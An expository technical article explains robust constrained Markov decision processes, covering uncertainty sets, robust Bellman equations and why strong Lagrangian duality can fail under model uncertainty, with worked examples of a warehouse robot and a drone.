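# Robust constrained Markov decision processes and the loss of strong duality under model uncertainty

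## What problem does a robust constrained MDP pose?

A robust constrained Markov decision process (RCMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decision-making. The decision-maker wants as much reward as possible, but must keep certain other totals above fixed levels and does not know exactly how the environment responds to its actions. The model comes from operations research and reinforcement learning and combines two older extensions of the Markov decision process. The constrained version adds requirements, such as a limit on collisions or energy use. The robust version replaces the single model of the environment with a set of candidate models and plans for the worst of them. The combination matters mainly because engineers train controllers in simulators, and a controller that respects a safety limit in simulation may break it on the real machine.

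### The plain Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition model $P$, where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. It also has a distribution $\mu$ over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

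A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. In the most general case it may use everything that has happened so far, as Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains in a set of lecture notes. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, though it may still choose at random there. Most work on RCMDPs considers only stationary policies, and $\pi$ stands for one of these from here on. The value of a policy is its expected discounted return:

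$$V(\pi,P) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A warehouse robot repeatedly comes to blind corners, where it drives either fast or slow. Slow driving always brings it into a clear aisle. Fast driving ends in a collision with probability $q$, which depends on how slippery the floor is, and otherwise in a clear aisle. From either a clear aisle or a collision, the robot reaches the next corner one step later. The reward is 1 for taking a corner fast, 0 for taking it slowly, and −1 for a collision, because of the lost time. In the simulator $q = 0.2$, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. Starting at a corner, a robot that always drives fast has an expected return of 4.32, against 0 for one that always drives slowly, so if only the return matters, it should always drive fast.

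A second description of the same robot will be more useful once constraints come in. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, define it as

$$d^{\pi}_P(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to one. If the robot tosses a fair coin at every corner, it spends about 26% of its discounted time taking corners fast, 26% taking them slowly, 43% in clear aisles and 5% in collisions. The return is the weighted sum $V(\pi,P) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}_P(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which is 2.16 here. It is linear in the occupancy measure, however complicated the dynamics are. But the occupancy measure depends on $P$ as well as on $\pi$, so the robot has more collisions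 on a slipperier floor even if it follows the same policy.

### Adding constraints

A constrained MDP (CMDP) keeps one total as the objective and puts limits on the others. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject treats a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay, low loss and high throughput, in the description of its publisher, Routledge. Write $V_0$ for the value of the reward and $V_1,\dots,V_m$ for the values of $m$ further quantities, the utilities. Each utility has a threshold $b_i$ that it must reach:

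$$\max_{\pi}\ V_0(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_i(\pi,P)\ \ge\ b_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

In many papers, the goal is to minimise one cost while keeping the others below budgets, which is the same problem with the signs reversed. In both forms the limit applies to an expected total, so individual runs can still violate it.

Suppose the robot collects one unit of utility each time it enters a clear aisle. Always driving slowly yields the maximum utility, 4.74. The warehouse owner sets the threshold at nine tenths of that, about 4.26, which allows a collision at one corner in ten. A robot that drives fast with probability $x$ collides at a fraction $0.2x$ of its corners, so $x$ can be at most one half. Reward rises with $x$, so the optimal policy is to choose between fast and slow with a fair coin. No deterministic stationary policy does as well, because always driving fast violates the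 constraint and always driving slowly earns no reward.

The coin-tossing policy also meets its threshold exactly. If the real floor is slightly more slippery than the simulated one, with $q = 0.22$, the utility drops to 4.22 and the robot violates its constraint. Any $q$ above 0.2 causes a violation. The same problem arises whenever a constraint reduces the achievable reward, because the optimal policy then meets the threshold exactly, and any change in the dynamics that lowers its utility makes it violate the constraint.

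Such changes are ordinary. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, list wear and tear and badly calibrated sensors among the causes. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone that runs out of battery and crashes because the test environment differs from the training environment.

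### Adding uncertainty about the model

The robust MDP deals with model error by planning against a whole uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition models. The robust value of a policy is its return under the worst of them:

$$\underline{V}_0(\pi) = \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} V_0(\pi,P).$$

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) treats this as a contest in which the decision-maker commits to a policy, and an adversary observes it and then picks the model under which it performs worst. The set of models usually surrounds a nominal model, which is the simulator or an estimate from data. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a set containing every model whose next-state probabilities stay within a fixed distance of the nominal ones at each state-action pair. If the nominal model is estimated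 from data, this distance can depend on the amount of data. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020) derives a radius that shrinks with the square root of the number of observed transitions. Sets like these are rectangular, which roughly means that the adversary chooses separately at each state-action pair. Without some such structure, even computing the worst case can be intractable.

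For the robot, let the uncertainty set contain every floor with $q$ between 0.15 and 0.25. The worst floor for driving fast is the most slippery one, which lowers the value of always driving fast from 4.32 to 4.08. Without a constraint, driving fast is still the best policy.

The RCMDP applies the worst case to everything at once. In the form that Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, give, it reads

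$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} V_0(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} V_i(\pi,P)\ \ge\ b_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

Each minimum is taken separately, so the model that is worst for the reward may differ from the one that is worst for a utility. A policy that satisfies the constraints does so under every model in the set, and, as Wang and colleagues point out, the optimal value is a lower bound on the optimal policy's reward under any of those models. Neither guarantee extends to models outside the set. The problem reduces to a CMDP if the set contains a single model and to a robust MDP if there are no constraints, as Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) note in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. Mankowitz and colleagues also define an objective that applies the worst case only to the constraint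 and evaluates reward under one model, for tasks where changes in the dynamics harm constraint satisfaction much more than the return.

The robot must now keep its collision rate at or below one corner in ten even when $q = 0.25$. That limits fast driving to 40% of corners.

| Share of corners taken fast | Reward, $q=0.20$ | Utility, $q=0.20$ | Reward, $q=0.25$ | Utility, $q=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
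| 100% (best without a constraint) | 4.32 | 3.79 | 4.08 | 3.55 |
| 50% (CMDP optimum) | 2.16 | 4.26 | 2.04 | 4.14 |
| 40% (RCMDP optimum) | 1.73 | 4.36 | 1.63 | 4.26 |
| 0% | 0 | 4.74 | 0 | 4.74 |

If the simulator was right, the robust policy gives up a fifth of the reward for protection it didn't need. How good this tradeoff is depends on the uncertainty set, which can be so wide that it wastes reward or so narrow that it leaves out the real floor.

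### The Lagrangian and its dual

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the constraints into prices. The Lagrangian adds to the reward each constraint's surplus, times a non-negative weight $\lambda_i$ that goes by the name of multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \underline{V}_0(\pi) + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\big(\underline{V}_i(\pi) - b_i\big).$$

The primal problem is the original one in a new notation:

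$$p^\star = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ L(\pi,\lambda).$$

If a policy misses a threshold, the inner minimum can make that multiplier as large as it likes and drive the Lagrangian to minus infinity. If the policy meets every threshold, the minimum sets the multipliers to zero and only the reward remains. The outer maximum therefore ranges in effect over the feasible policies. The dual problem swaps the order:

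$$d^\star = \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ L(\pi,\lambda).$$

The dual is attractive because its inner problem has no constraints. Primal-dual methods alternate between two steps. They first look for the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian for fixed multipliers, then adjust the multipliers, raising each one if its constraint is violated and lowering it if the constraint has slack.

Weak duality is the inequality

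$$d^\star\ \ge\ p^\star,$$

and it always holds. For any feasible policy and any non-negative multipliers, the surplus terms cannot be negative, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the reward. Its maximum over policies is then an upper bound on the best feasible reward, and the dual problem looks for the smallest such bound. For the robot, a multiplier of 2 gives a bound of 2.66 and a multiplier of 5 gives 2.37. The best multiplier, about 3.44, gives 1.63, which is exactly what the optimal policy guarantees. The bound is tight here because the same slippery floor is worst for both the reward and the utility, which makes the problem a CMDP in disguise. In general $d^\star$ can stay strictly above $p^\star$, and the difference is the duality gap.

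Most results about duality also assume Slater's condition, which says that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare:

$$\text{there are a policy } \bar\pi \text{ and a } \zeta>0 \text{ with } \underline{V}_i(\bar\pi) - b_i \ge \zeta \text{ for every } i.$$

The robot satisfies Slater's condition, since always driving slowly exceeds the threshold by 0.47 on every floor in the set. The condition keeps the multipliers finite. Each unit added to a multiplier raises the Lagrangian of $\bar\pi$ by at least $\zeta$, so very large multipliers give useless bounds. With a single constraint and rewards between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues show that the best multiplier is at most $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$, so an algorithm can search a bounded range. Slater's condition also closes the duality gap in a CMDP, but not in an RCMDP.

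### What counts as near-optimal

Algorithms return approximate answers, so their guarantees come with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. In a plain MDP a policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Constraints call for a second condition. The 2024 paper by Kitamura and colleagues uses costs and budgets; in terms of utilities and thresholds, its definition is

$$\underline{V}_0(\pi)\ \ge\ p^\star-\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underline{V}_i(\pi)\ \ge\ b_i-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } i.$$

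An $\varepsilon$-optimal policy may therefore violate each constraint by up to $\varepsilon$ and so earn more than the true optimum. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the robot could take 44% of its corners fast, raising its worst-case reward from 1.63 to 1.80.

Kitamura and colleagues add that a slightly stricter threshold removes the violation. It does, but it also lowers the reward. If the owner raises the robot's threshold by 0.05, the best worst-case reward falls by 0.17, more than three times the tolerance, because the multiplier is 3.44 units of reward per unit of threshold. So "$\varepsilon$-optimal" and "feasible and within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward" are different criteria, and published guarantees do not all use the same one. Ganguly and colleagues aim for the stricter one, which allows no violation.

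### How robust and constrained MDPs came together

Research on constrained MDPs (CMDPs) and research on robust MDPs developed separately. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman (1998) studied the Lagrangian approach to CMDPs and a related linear program. His 1999 book built a general theory on occupancy measures, linear programming and Lagrangians. In both works, Altman assumed that the transition model was known.

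Robust MDPs were developed because the transition model is not known exactly. Analysts estimate it from historical data, and Iyengar warned that the optimal policy is quite sensitive to errors in the estimate. Worst-case formulations go back at least to Satia and Lave in 1973, but the standard references became two papers from 2005, the journal version of Iyengar's report and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both extended dynamic programming, which works backwards from future values, to the worst case, but neither dealt with constraints. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that robustness requires practically no extra computing for well-chosen uncertainty sets. In their path-planning example, the robust route had a much better worst-case expected travel time even with only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty.

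Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues, working in formal verification, came close to combining the two in *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2017). They looked for strategies that satisfy several bounds at once for every choice of transition probabilities within given intervals. One of their motivating examples is a robot that trades the probability of a safe run against travel time. They proved the problem PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is believed to have no efficient algorithm, and approximated the achievable trade-offs instead.

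The RCMDP got its name in October 2020, when two groups proposed it. Russel and colleagues wanted to combine the theories of robust and constrained MDPs so that policies trained in simulation would keep their guarantees in the real world, and they tried a Lagrangian method on an inventory problem. Mankowitz and colleagues, at DeepMind, applied the same idea to deep reinforcement learning for simulated robots. Two years later, Wang and colleagues objected that both methods were heuristics because they evaluated a policy in the worst case but then changed it with an update designed for ordinary MDPs, which might not improve its worst-case performance. Wang and colleagues' own primal-dual method used the true gradient. They had first expected the duality gap to be zero, as in a CMDP, but found that the usual proof fails.

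Ma and colleagues settled the question in 2025 by giving an explicit RCMDP with a duality gap. In 2024, Kitamura and colleagues had already proposed avoiding the Lagrangian and announced the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy, but an erratum has since withdrawn that guarantee. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) extends the work on algorithms to agents that face an adversary while they are still learning. However, Kitamura and colleagues showed in 2026 that finding an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy can be NP-hard even with rectangular uncertainty sets, so no algorithm can do it efficiently on every RCMDP unless P = NP.

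## What must the uncertainty set look like for the worst case to be computable?

An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many models, and a policy's return depends on the model in a complicated way because changing one transition alters which states the policy visits later. Finding the worst model is still easy if the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state doesn't limit its choice in another.

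### Three kinds of set

An sa-rectangular set is a product over state-action pairs:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{sa},\qquad \mathcal{P}_{sa}\subseteq\Delta(\mathcal{S}),$$

where $\Delta(\mathcal{S})$ is the set of all probability distributions over the states. The adversary picks a next-state distribution for each pair without regard to the others, and every combination of permitted choices is a model in the set. The warehouse robot's set is sa-rectangular for a trivial reason: fast driving at a corner is the only uncertain pair.

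An s-rectangular set is a product over states only:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s},\qquad \mathcal{P}_{s}\subseteq\Delta(\mathcal{S})^{\mathcal{A}}.$$

Each element of $\mathcal{P}_s$ lists one next-state distribution per action, so the set can link the actions at a state. Suppose the robot could take a corner either fast or very fast, on the same floor. An s-rectangular set can include only models in which the floor is equally slippery for both actions, whereas an sa-rectangular set would let the adversary choose a dry floor for one action and a wet floor for the other. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

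Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, studied a third kind, the r-rectangular or factor set, which links different states:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^{i}_{sa}\,w^{i},\qquad w^{i}\in\mathcal{W}^{i}.$$

The weights $u^i_{sa}$ are known and add up to one for each state-action pair. The factors $w^i$ are unknown next-state distributions, and the adversary picks each from its own set $\mathcal{W}^i$. The choice of a factor affects every state-action pair where its weight is nonzero, such as several corners that share a floor. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's smallest example, two states have one action each and the same unknown next-state distribution. The smallest s-rectangular set that contains this uncertainty set also includes models in which the two distributions differ.

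### The robust Bellman equation

Write $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $v(s)$ for its return from $s$. If the model $P$ is known, the returns satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits each return into the reward now and the discounted return from the next state:

$$v(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

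The robust Bellman equation lets the adversary minimise the right-hand side separately at each state. For an s-rectangular set it is

$$v(s)=\min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

For an sa-rectangular set the minimum moves inside the sum, because the adversary can treat each action separately:

$$v(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

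The equation minimises one step at a time and the robust value minimises over whole models, so it isn't obvious that the equation's solution is the robust value. Grand-Clément proves this for closed sets by treating the right-hand side as an operation that turns one guess at $v$ into another. Each application multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most $\gamma$, so the equation has exactly one solution and repeated application converges to it. With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 applications cut the error to under 1% of its initial size.

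The minimising distributions at all the states together form one model $P^\star$, which belongs to the set because the set is rectangular. This is the only step that needs rectangularity. The solution $v$ satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for $P^\star$, so it is the policy's return under $P^\star$. Replacing the minimiser with any other model $P$ in the set cannot lower the right-hand side. Applying the Bellman equation for $P$ repeatedly never lowers the result, which converges to the return under $P$. So $v(s)$ is at most the return under $P$ from every state $s$, which means that the single model $P^\star$ is worst for all starting states.

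In effect, the adversary faces a Markov decision process whose actions at state $s$ are the elements of $\mathcal{P}_s$. Like an ordinary decision-maker, it can choose freely at each state, so it has one policy that is best from every starting state.

Let $v$ be the return from a corner for a robot that always drives fast. The return from a clear aisle is then $0.9v$, and the return from a collision is $0.9v-1$. The adversary makes collisions as likely as it can by choosing $q=0.25$, so $v=1+0.9\,(0.9v-0.25)$. This gives $v\approx4.08$, the worst-case return in the earlier table.

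### Why evaluation is hard without this structure

A drone flies to a depot and back and earns 10 points for each leg it finishes on time. The same unknown wind affects both legs. The drone finishes the outward leg on time with probability $p$ and the return leg with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Without discounting, its expected total is 10 points for every $p$, so its robust value is 10. The robust Bellman equation would give a value of 0, because it would use $p=0$ on the way out and $p=1$ on the way back, even though no single wind in the set has both values.

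The equation gives too low a value here. For some non-rectangular sets it gives the right value, but it never gives one that is too high, because it minimizes over a larger, rectangular set that contains all the patchwork models, and a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. For the drone, trying every $p$ would give the right answer. No such shortcut is known when many states are linked in complicated ways. Goyal and Grand-Clement credit Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) and Goh and colleagues (2014) with proving that evaluating even one fixed policy is then NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

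Grand-Clément adapts the proof by Goh and colleagues, which starts from the question of whether a directed graph has a tour that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to the start. The vertices are the states, and each state has a single action, so only the adversary makes choices. The adversary chooses transition probabilities along the edges, and the probabilities into each vertex must sum to one, which links the states. The reward is 1 at the starting vertex and 0 elsewhere, so the adversary tries to keep the walk away from the start for as long as possible. The inflow condition caps the average time between visits at the number of vertices, $n$, so the return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, which is 2.44 for five vertices and $\gamma=0.9$. The return reaches this bound only if the walk comes back after exactly $n$ steps every time, which requires the graph to have a tour. Computing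 the robust value would therefore determine whether a tour exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

The uncertainty set in this proof is convex and fully described by linear constraints, so the difficulty comes from the links between states. Without the inflow condition, the set is rectangular and the problem is easy. For sa-rectangular sets given by linear inequalities, Pérez (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that a linear program evaluates a policy exactly in polynomial time.

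Rectangularity is also close to necessary. In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) find that only s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets allow a Bellman equation to give the right worst case for every possible reward. Grand-Clément describes harmless exceptions, in which a set lacks some mixtures of its models but still works because the adversary never needs them.

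### The worst case at a single step

The robust Bellman equation leaves one small problem to solve at each state-action pair. Given the nominal next-state probabilities $\hat p$ and the values $v$ of the next states, the adversary chooses the permitted distribution with the lowest average value. This problem has a simple solution for three common uncertainty sets.

A contamination set replaces a share $\rho$ of the nominal distribution with anything the adversary likes. The adversary puts that share on the worst state:

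$$\min_{p}\ p\cdot v=(1-\rho)\,\hat p\cdot v+\rho\,\min_{s'}v(s').$$

A total variation set lets the adversary move up to $\rho$ of probability from some states to others, so that $\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|\le\rho$. The adversary takes it from the best states and gives it to the worst:

$$\min_{p}\ p\cdot v=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\min\big(v(s'),\eta\big)-\rho\,\big(\eta-\min_{s'}v(s')\big)\Big\}.$$

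Here $\eta$ is a cap on next-state values and ranges from the lowest of them to the highest. The adversary takes probability from the states with values above $\eta$. If the highest-value state has nominal probability of at least $\rho$, the worst-case expected value is $\hat p\cdot v-\rho\,(\max v-\min v)$.

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) set contains the distributions whose relative entropy $\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\big(p(s')/\hat p(s')\big)$ is at most $\rho$. Its worst case needs a search over one positive number:

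$$\min_{p}\ p\cdot v=\sup_{\beta>0}\Big\{-\beta\log\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\beta}-\beta\rho\Big\}.$$

The worst distribution here usually multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-v(s')/\beta}$ and rescales, so probability drifts smoothly towards low-value states.

Suppose there are two next states, worth 10 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the nominal average is 9. Under 10% contamination, the worst-case average is $0.9\times 9+0.1\times 0=8.1$. Under a total variation set that allows 0.1 of probability to move, the worst distribution is 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an average of 8.0. Contamination lowers the average slightly less because a tenth of the probability it replaces was already on the bad state.

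| Set, with $\rho=0.1$ | Worst average, nominal 0.9 and 0.1 | Worst average, nominal 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Total variation | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| KL | 7.4 | 10.0 |

The same $\rho$ means different things in different sets, so a radius of 0.1 may cover very different errors in two papers. The last column matters more for safety, because a KL set of this form can never give probability to an event that the nominal model rules out. If a simulator contains no collisions, neither does any model in a KL set around it, however large the radius. Contamination and total variation sets do include models in which such events can occur.

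### One model for ever, or a new one at every step

So far the adversary has picked one model at the start and kept to it. If the policy is stationary and the set is rectangular, letting the adversary pick a new model from the set at every step does not make the worst case any worse. The adversary then faces a Markov decision process, in which some stationary rule does at least as well as any rule that varies with time or history. A guarantee for a fixed floor therefore also covers a floor that is damp in the morning and dry by noon, as long as its model stays within the set.

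The two adversaries can differ if the policy has memory. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) examines 36 combinations of decision-maker and adversary. The robust Bellman equation holds for every sa-rectangular set in the study. It also holds for every s-rectangular set that is convex (contains all mixtures of its members), provided the decision-maker can randomise. In every case where the equation fails, the set is s-rectangular and the decision-maker can use more information than the adversary, and may learn what the adversary has chosen.

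In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, one of two actions leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and after either the process returns to the start. The uncertainty set contains only two models, which differ in which action leads to the reward. If the model is fixed, a policy with memory can try one action at random, see where it leads and choose correctly from then on. With $\gamma=0.9$ it earns 4.29. An adversary who can swap the actions at each visit holds it to 2.37, the same as tossing a coin every time. If the set also contained all mixtures of the two models, an adversary who must keep one model could also hold the policy to 2.37 by choosing the equal mixture, because both actions would then succeed half the time and memory wouldn't help.

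If the uncertainty set is not rectangular, the adversary can benefit from changing the model partway through, even against a stationary policy. For example, the drone's robust value is 10 if the wind must stay constant and 0 if it can reverse halfway.

### Are rectangular sets too pessimistic?

The rectangular value of 0 for the drone is therefore correct if the wind can change direction during the flight. If the wind stays fixed, 0 is too pessimistic, and a drone that earns 10 points in every possible wind would fail a requirement of at least 5. In a constrained problem, this pessimism shrinks the set of policies that count as safe and may leave it empty.

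Factor sets were an attempt to avoid this. In Goyal and Grand-Clément's two numerical examples, policies built on factor sets had better worst-case and nominal rewards than policies built on s-rectangular sets. Grand-Clément and colleagues later showed that the links between states cannot explain these gains. Factor sets fit a Bellman equation only if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, and in that case a factor set gives every policy the same worst-case value as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. This follows from the formula for factor sets, because the adversary does best at every state-action pair by minimizing $w^i\cdot v$ for each factor $w^i$, so the same choice of factor is worst for all the pairs that share it. The gains in the 2018 experiments must then have come from comparing a factor set with a rectangular set that was larger than necessary.

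When dynamic programming can handle a linked set, some rectangular set gives policies the same worst-case values. Linked sets that give different values need other methods, often approximate ones. A more practical way to reduce pessimism is to keep the set rectangular but choose its contents carefully. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets the adversary only mix a few given simulators, for example inventory models with low, normal and peak demand. The mixture may change from state to state, but the adversary cannot use transitions that no simulator produces.

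### Why two worst cases do not add up

A robust constrained problem has several robust values, one for the reward and one for each utility. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, each value is easy to compute from its own robust Bellman equation. The Lagrangian adds these values, and the sum is harder to work with.

In a CMDP there is only one model. The reward's value plus $\lambda$ times the utility's value is then just the value of a combined reward, $r_0+\lambda r_1$, where $r_1$ is the utility collected at each step. One Bellman equation covers it. With uncertainty, each term has its own minimum:

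$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}V_0(\pi,P)+\lambda\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}V_1(\pi,P)\ \le\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\big[V_0(\pi,P)+\lambda V_1(\pi,P)\big].$$

The Lagrangian contains the left-hand side. The right-hand side is the robust value of the combined reward and has a Bellman equation. The two sides are equal if one model is worst for both terms, as the slippery floor is for the robot. Otherwise, an algorithm that combines the rewards overestimates the Lagrangian.

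The total variation example shows that no other single equation can replace it. Take $\lambda=1$ and the same nominal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the first next state is worth 10 in reward and 0 in utility, and the second is worth 0 in reward and 10 in utility. The worst case for the reward is 8, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the worst case for the utility is 0, with probabilities 1 and 0, so the separate worst cases add up to 8. Now suppose both states are worth 5 in reward and 5 in utility. The adversary can't lower either value, so the worst cases add up to 10. Each next state has a combined value of 10 in both examples, so an equation that uses only the combined values gives the same answer for both, but the correct answers are 8 and 10.

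When each objective has its own transition model, an algorithm can still evaluate a fixed policy by solving one equation per objective and adding the results. Finding the policy that maximises the Lagrangian is much harder, because dynamic programming ranks actions by a single number for each next state, and no such number exists here. Grand-Clément shows that the combinations of values that stationary policies can reach form a convex set if the objectives share one transition model. With separate models, this set may not be convex.

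## Why does strong duality hold without uncertainty and fail with it?

When the transition model is known, the best Lagrangian bound $d^\star$ equals the best feasible reward $p^\star$. The proof uses the fact that for any two policies, some third policy achieves the average of their rewards and the average of their utilities. With an uncertainty set, there may be no such policy, and a duality gap can occur with only two states.

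### The proof for a known model

The example comes from Ma and colleagues. Each step in state $s_0$ gives one unit of reward, and each step in $s_1$ gives one unit of utility. In $s_0$ the agent can stay or try to move to $s_1$. From $s_1$ it always returns to $s_0$. The process starts in $s_0$ and the discount factor is 0.5. A stationary policy is a single number $x$, the probability of trying to move.

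Let $m$ be the probability that an attempted move succeeds. From $s_0$ the agent collects 1 and then either stays, with probability $1-mx$, or spends one unrewarded step in $s_1$ before coming back. Its return $v$ therefore satisfies $v = 1 + 0.5\,[(1-mx)\,v + mx\cdot 0.5\,v]$. Every step pays one unit of something, so reward and utility add up to $1/(1-0.5)=2$. This gives

$$V_0 = \frac{2}{1+0.5\,mx},\qquad V_1 = 2 - V_0 = \frac{mx}{1+0.5\,mx}.$$

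For now, suppose $m$ is known to be 0.5. Always staying earns a reward of 2 and no utility, and always moving earns a reward of 1.6 and a utility of 0.4.

The proof starts from the fact that every return is linear in the occupancy measure $d$. It then needs to know which occupancy measures are possible. An agent is in a state either because it started there or because it has just arrived, so every policy satisfies the flow equations

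$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a')\qquad\text{for every } s.$$

These equations are linear in $d$, and so is the requirement that no entry is negative. Any weighted average of two solutions is therefore also a solution, which means the solutions form a convex set.

Every solution also belongs to a stationary policy. To find it, divide each entry by the total for its state:

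$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{b} d(s,b)}.$$

In a state whose total is zero, the policy can choose any action. Because $\gamma<1$, the flow equations for a fixed policy have only one solution, so the policy's occupancy measure is the original $d$. Policies with memory add no new occupancy measures, because theirs satisfy the same flow equations. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023) note in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* that textbooks have reported this equivalence for decades when states and actions are countable.

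In the example, the policy that always stays spends all its discounted time in $s_0$, while the policy that always moves spends 80% there and 20% in $s_1$. The average is 90% in $s_0$ and 10% in $s_1$. Attempted moves account for 40 of the 90 percentage points in $s_0$, so the policy with this occupancy measure has $x = 4/9$. It earns a reward of 1.8 and a utility of 0.2, halfway between the two original policies. Tossing a fair coin in $s_0$ would not give this average, because the policy that always moves is in $s_0$ less often and so contributes fewer than half of the decisions there.

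*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) gets from averaging to duality with the perturbation function. For a single constraint, this function $f(b)$ gives the best reward at threshold $b$. If one policy is optimal at threshold $b_1$ and another at $b_2$, their average meets the threshold $(b_1+b_2)/2$ and earns $(f(b_1)+f(b_2))/2$. The best policy at that threshold does at least as well. The same holds for unequal weights, so $f$ is concave, which means its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points.

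A concave graph has a line through each interior point that lies on or above the whole graph. Take such a line at the actual threshold $b$ and call its slope $-\lambda^\star$. Since a higher threshold never raises the best reward, $\lambda^\star$ is not negative. Every policy $\pi$ is feasible for a threshold equal to its own utility, so

$$V_0(\pi)\ \le\ f\big(V_1(\pi)\big)\ \le\ f(b)-\lambda^\star\big(V_1(\pi)-b\big).$$

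Moving the last term to the left gives $L(\pi,\lambda^\star)\le f(b)=p^\star$ for every policy, so $d^\star\le p^\star$. Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so the gap is zero. With several constraints, a hyperplane replaces the line.

Slater's condition ensures that the line is not vertical. It requires some policy to achieve a utility strictly above the threshold $b$, so the graph continues on both sides of $b$. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions does not need the condition, because the problem is a linear program in $d$, and such a program has no duality gap as long as some policy is feasible. Paternain and colleagues need it because they allow continuous states and actions. They also show that little is lost by using neural-network policies. If a network can match any policy to within $\epsilon$ in every state, their occupancy measures differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

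The proof relies on policies that can choose at random. If the agent in the example could only always stay or always move, at a threshold of 0.2 it would have to always move and earn 1.6, while the dual bound would still be 1.8. The proof also relies on totals that are linear in the occupancy measure. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the discounted total in the constraint with the highest cost along the way, and shows that a duality gap can then appear even under Slater's condition.

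### Why averaging breaks down

A robust value is still a weighted sum of rewards, with the weights given by the policy's occupancy measure under its worst-case model. But that model can change with the policy, so the flow equations no longer have a fixed $P$. The occupancy measures of two policies may come from different models, and their average need not be the worst-case occupancy measure of any policy.

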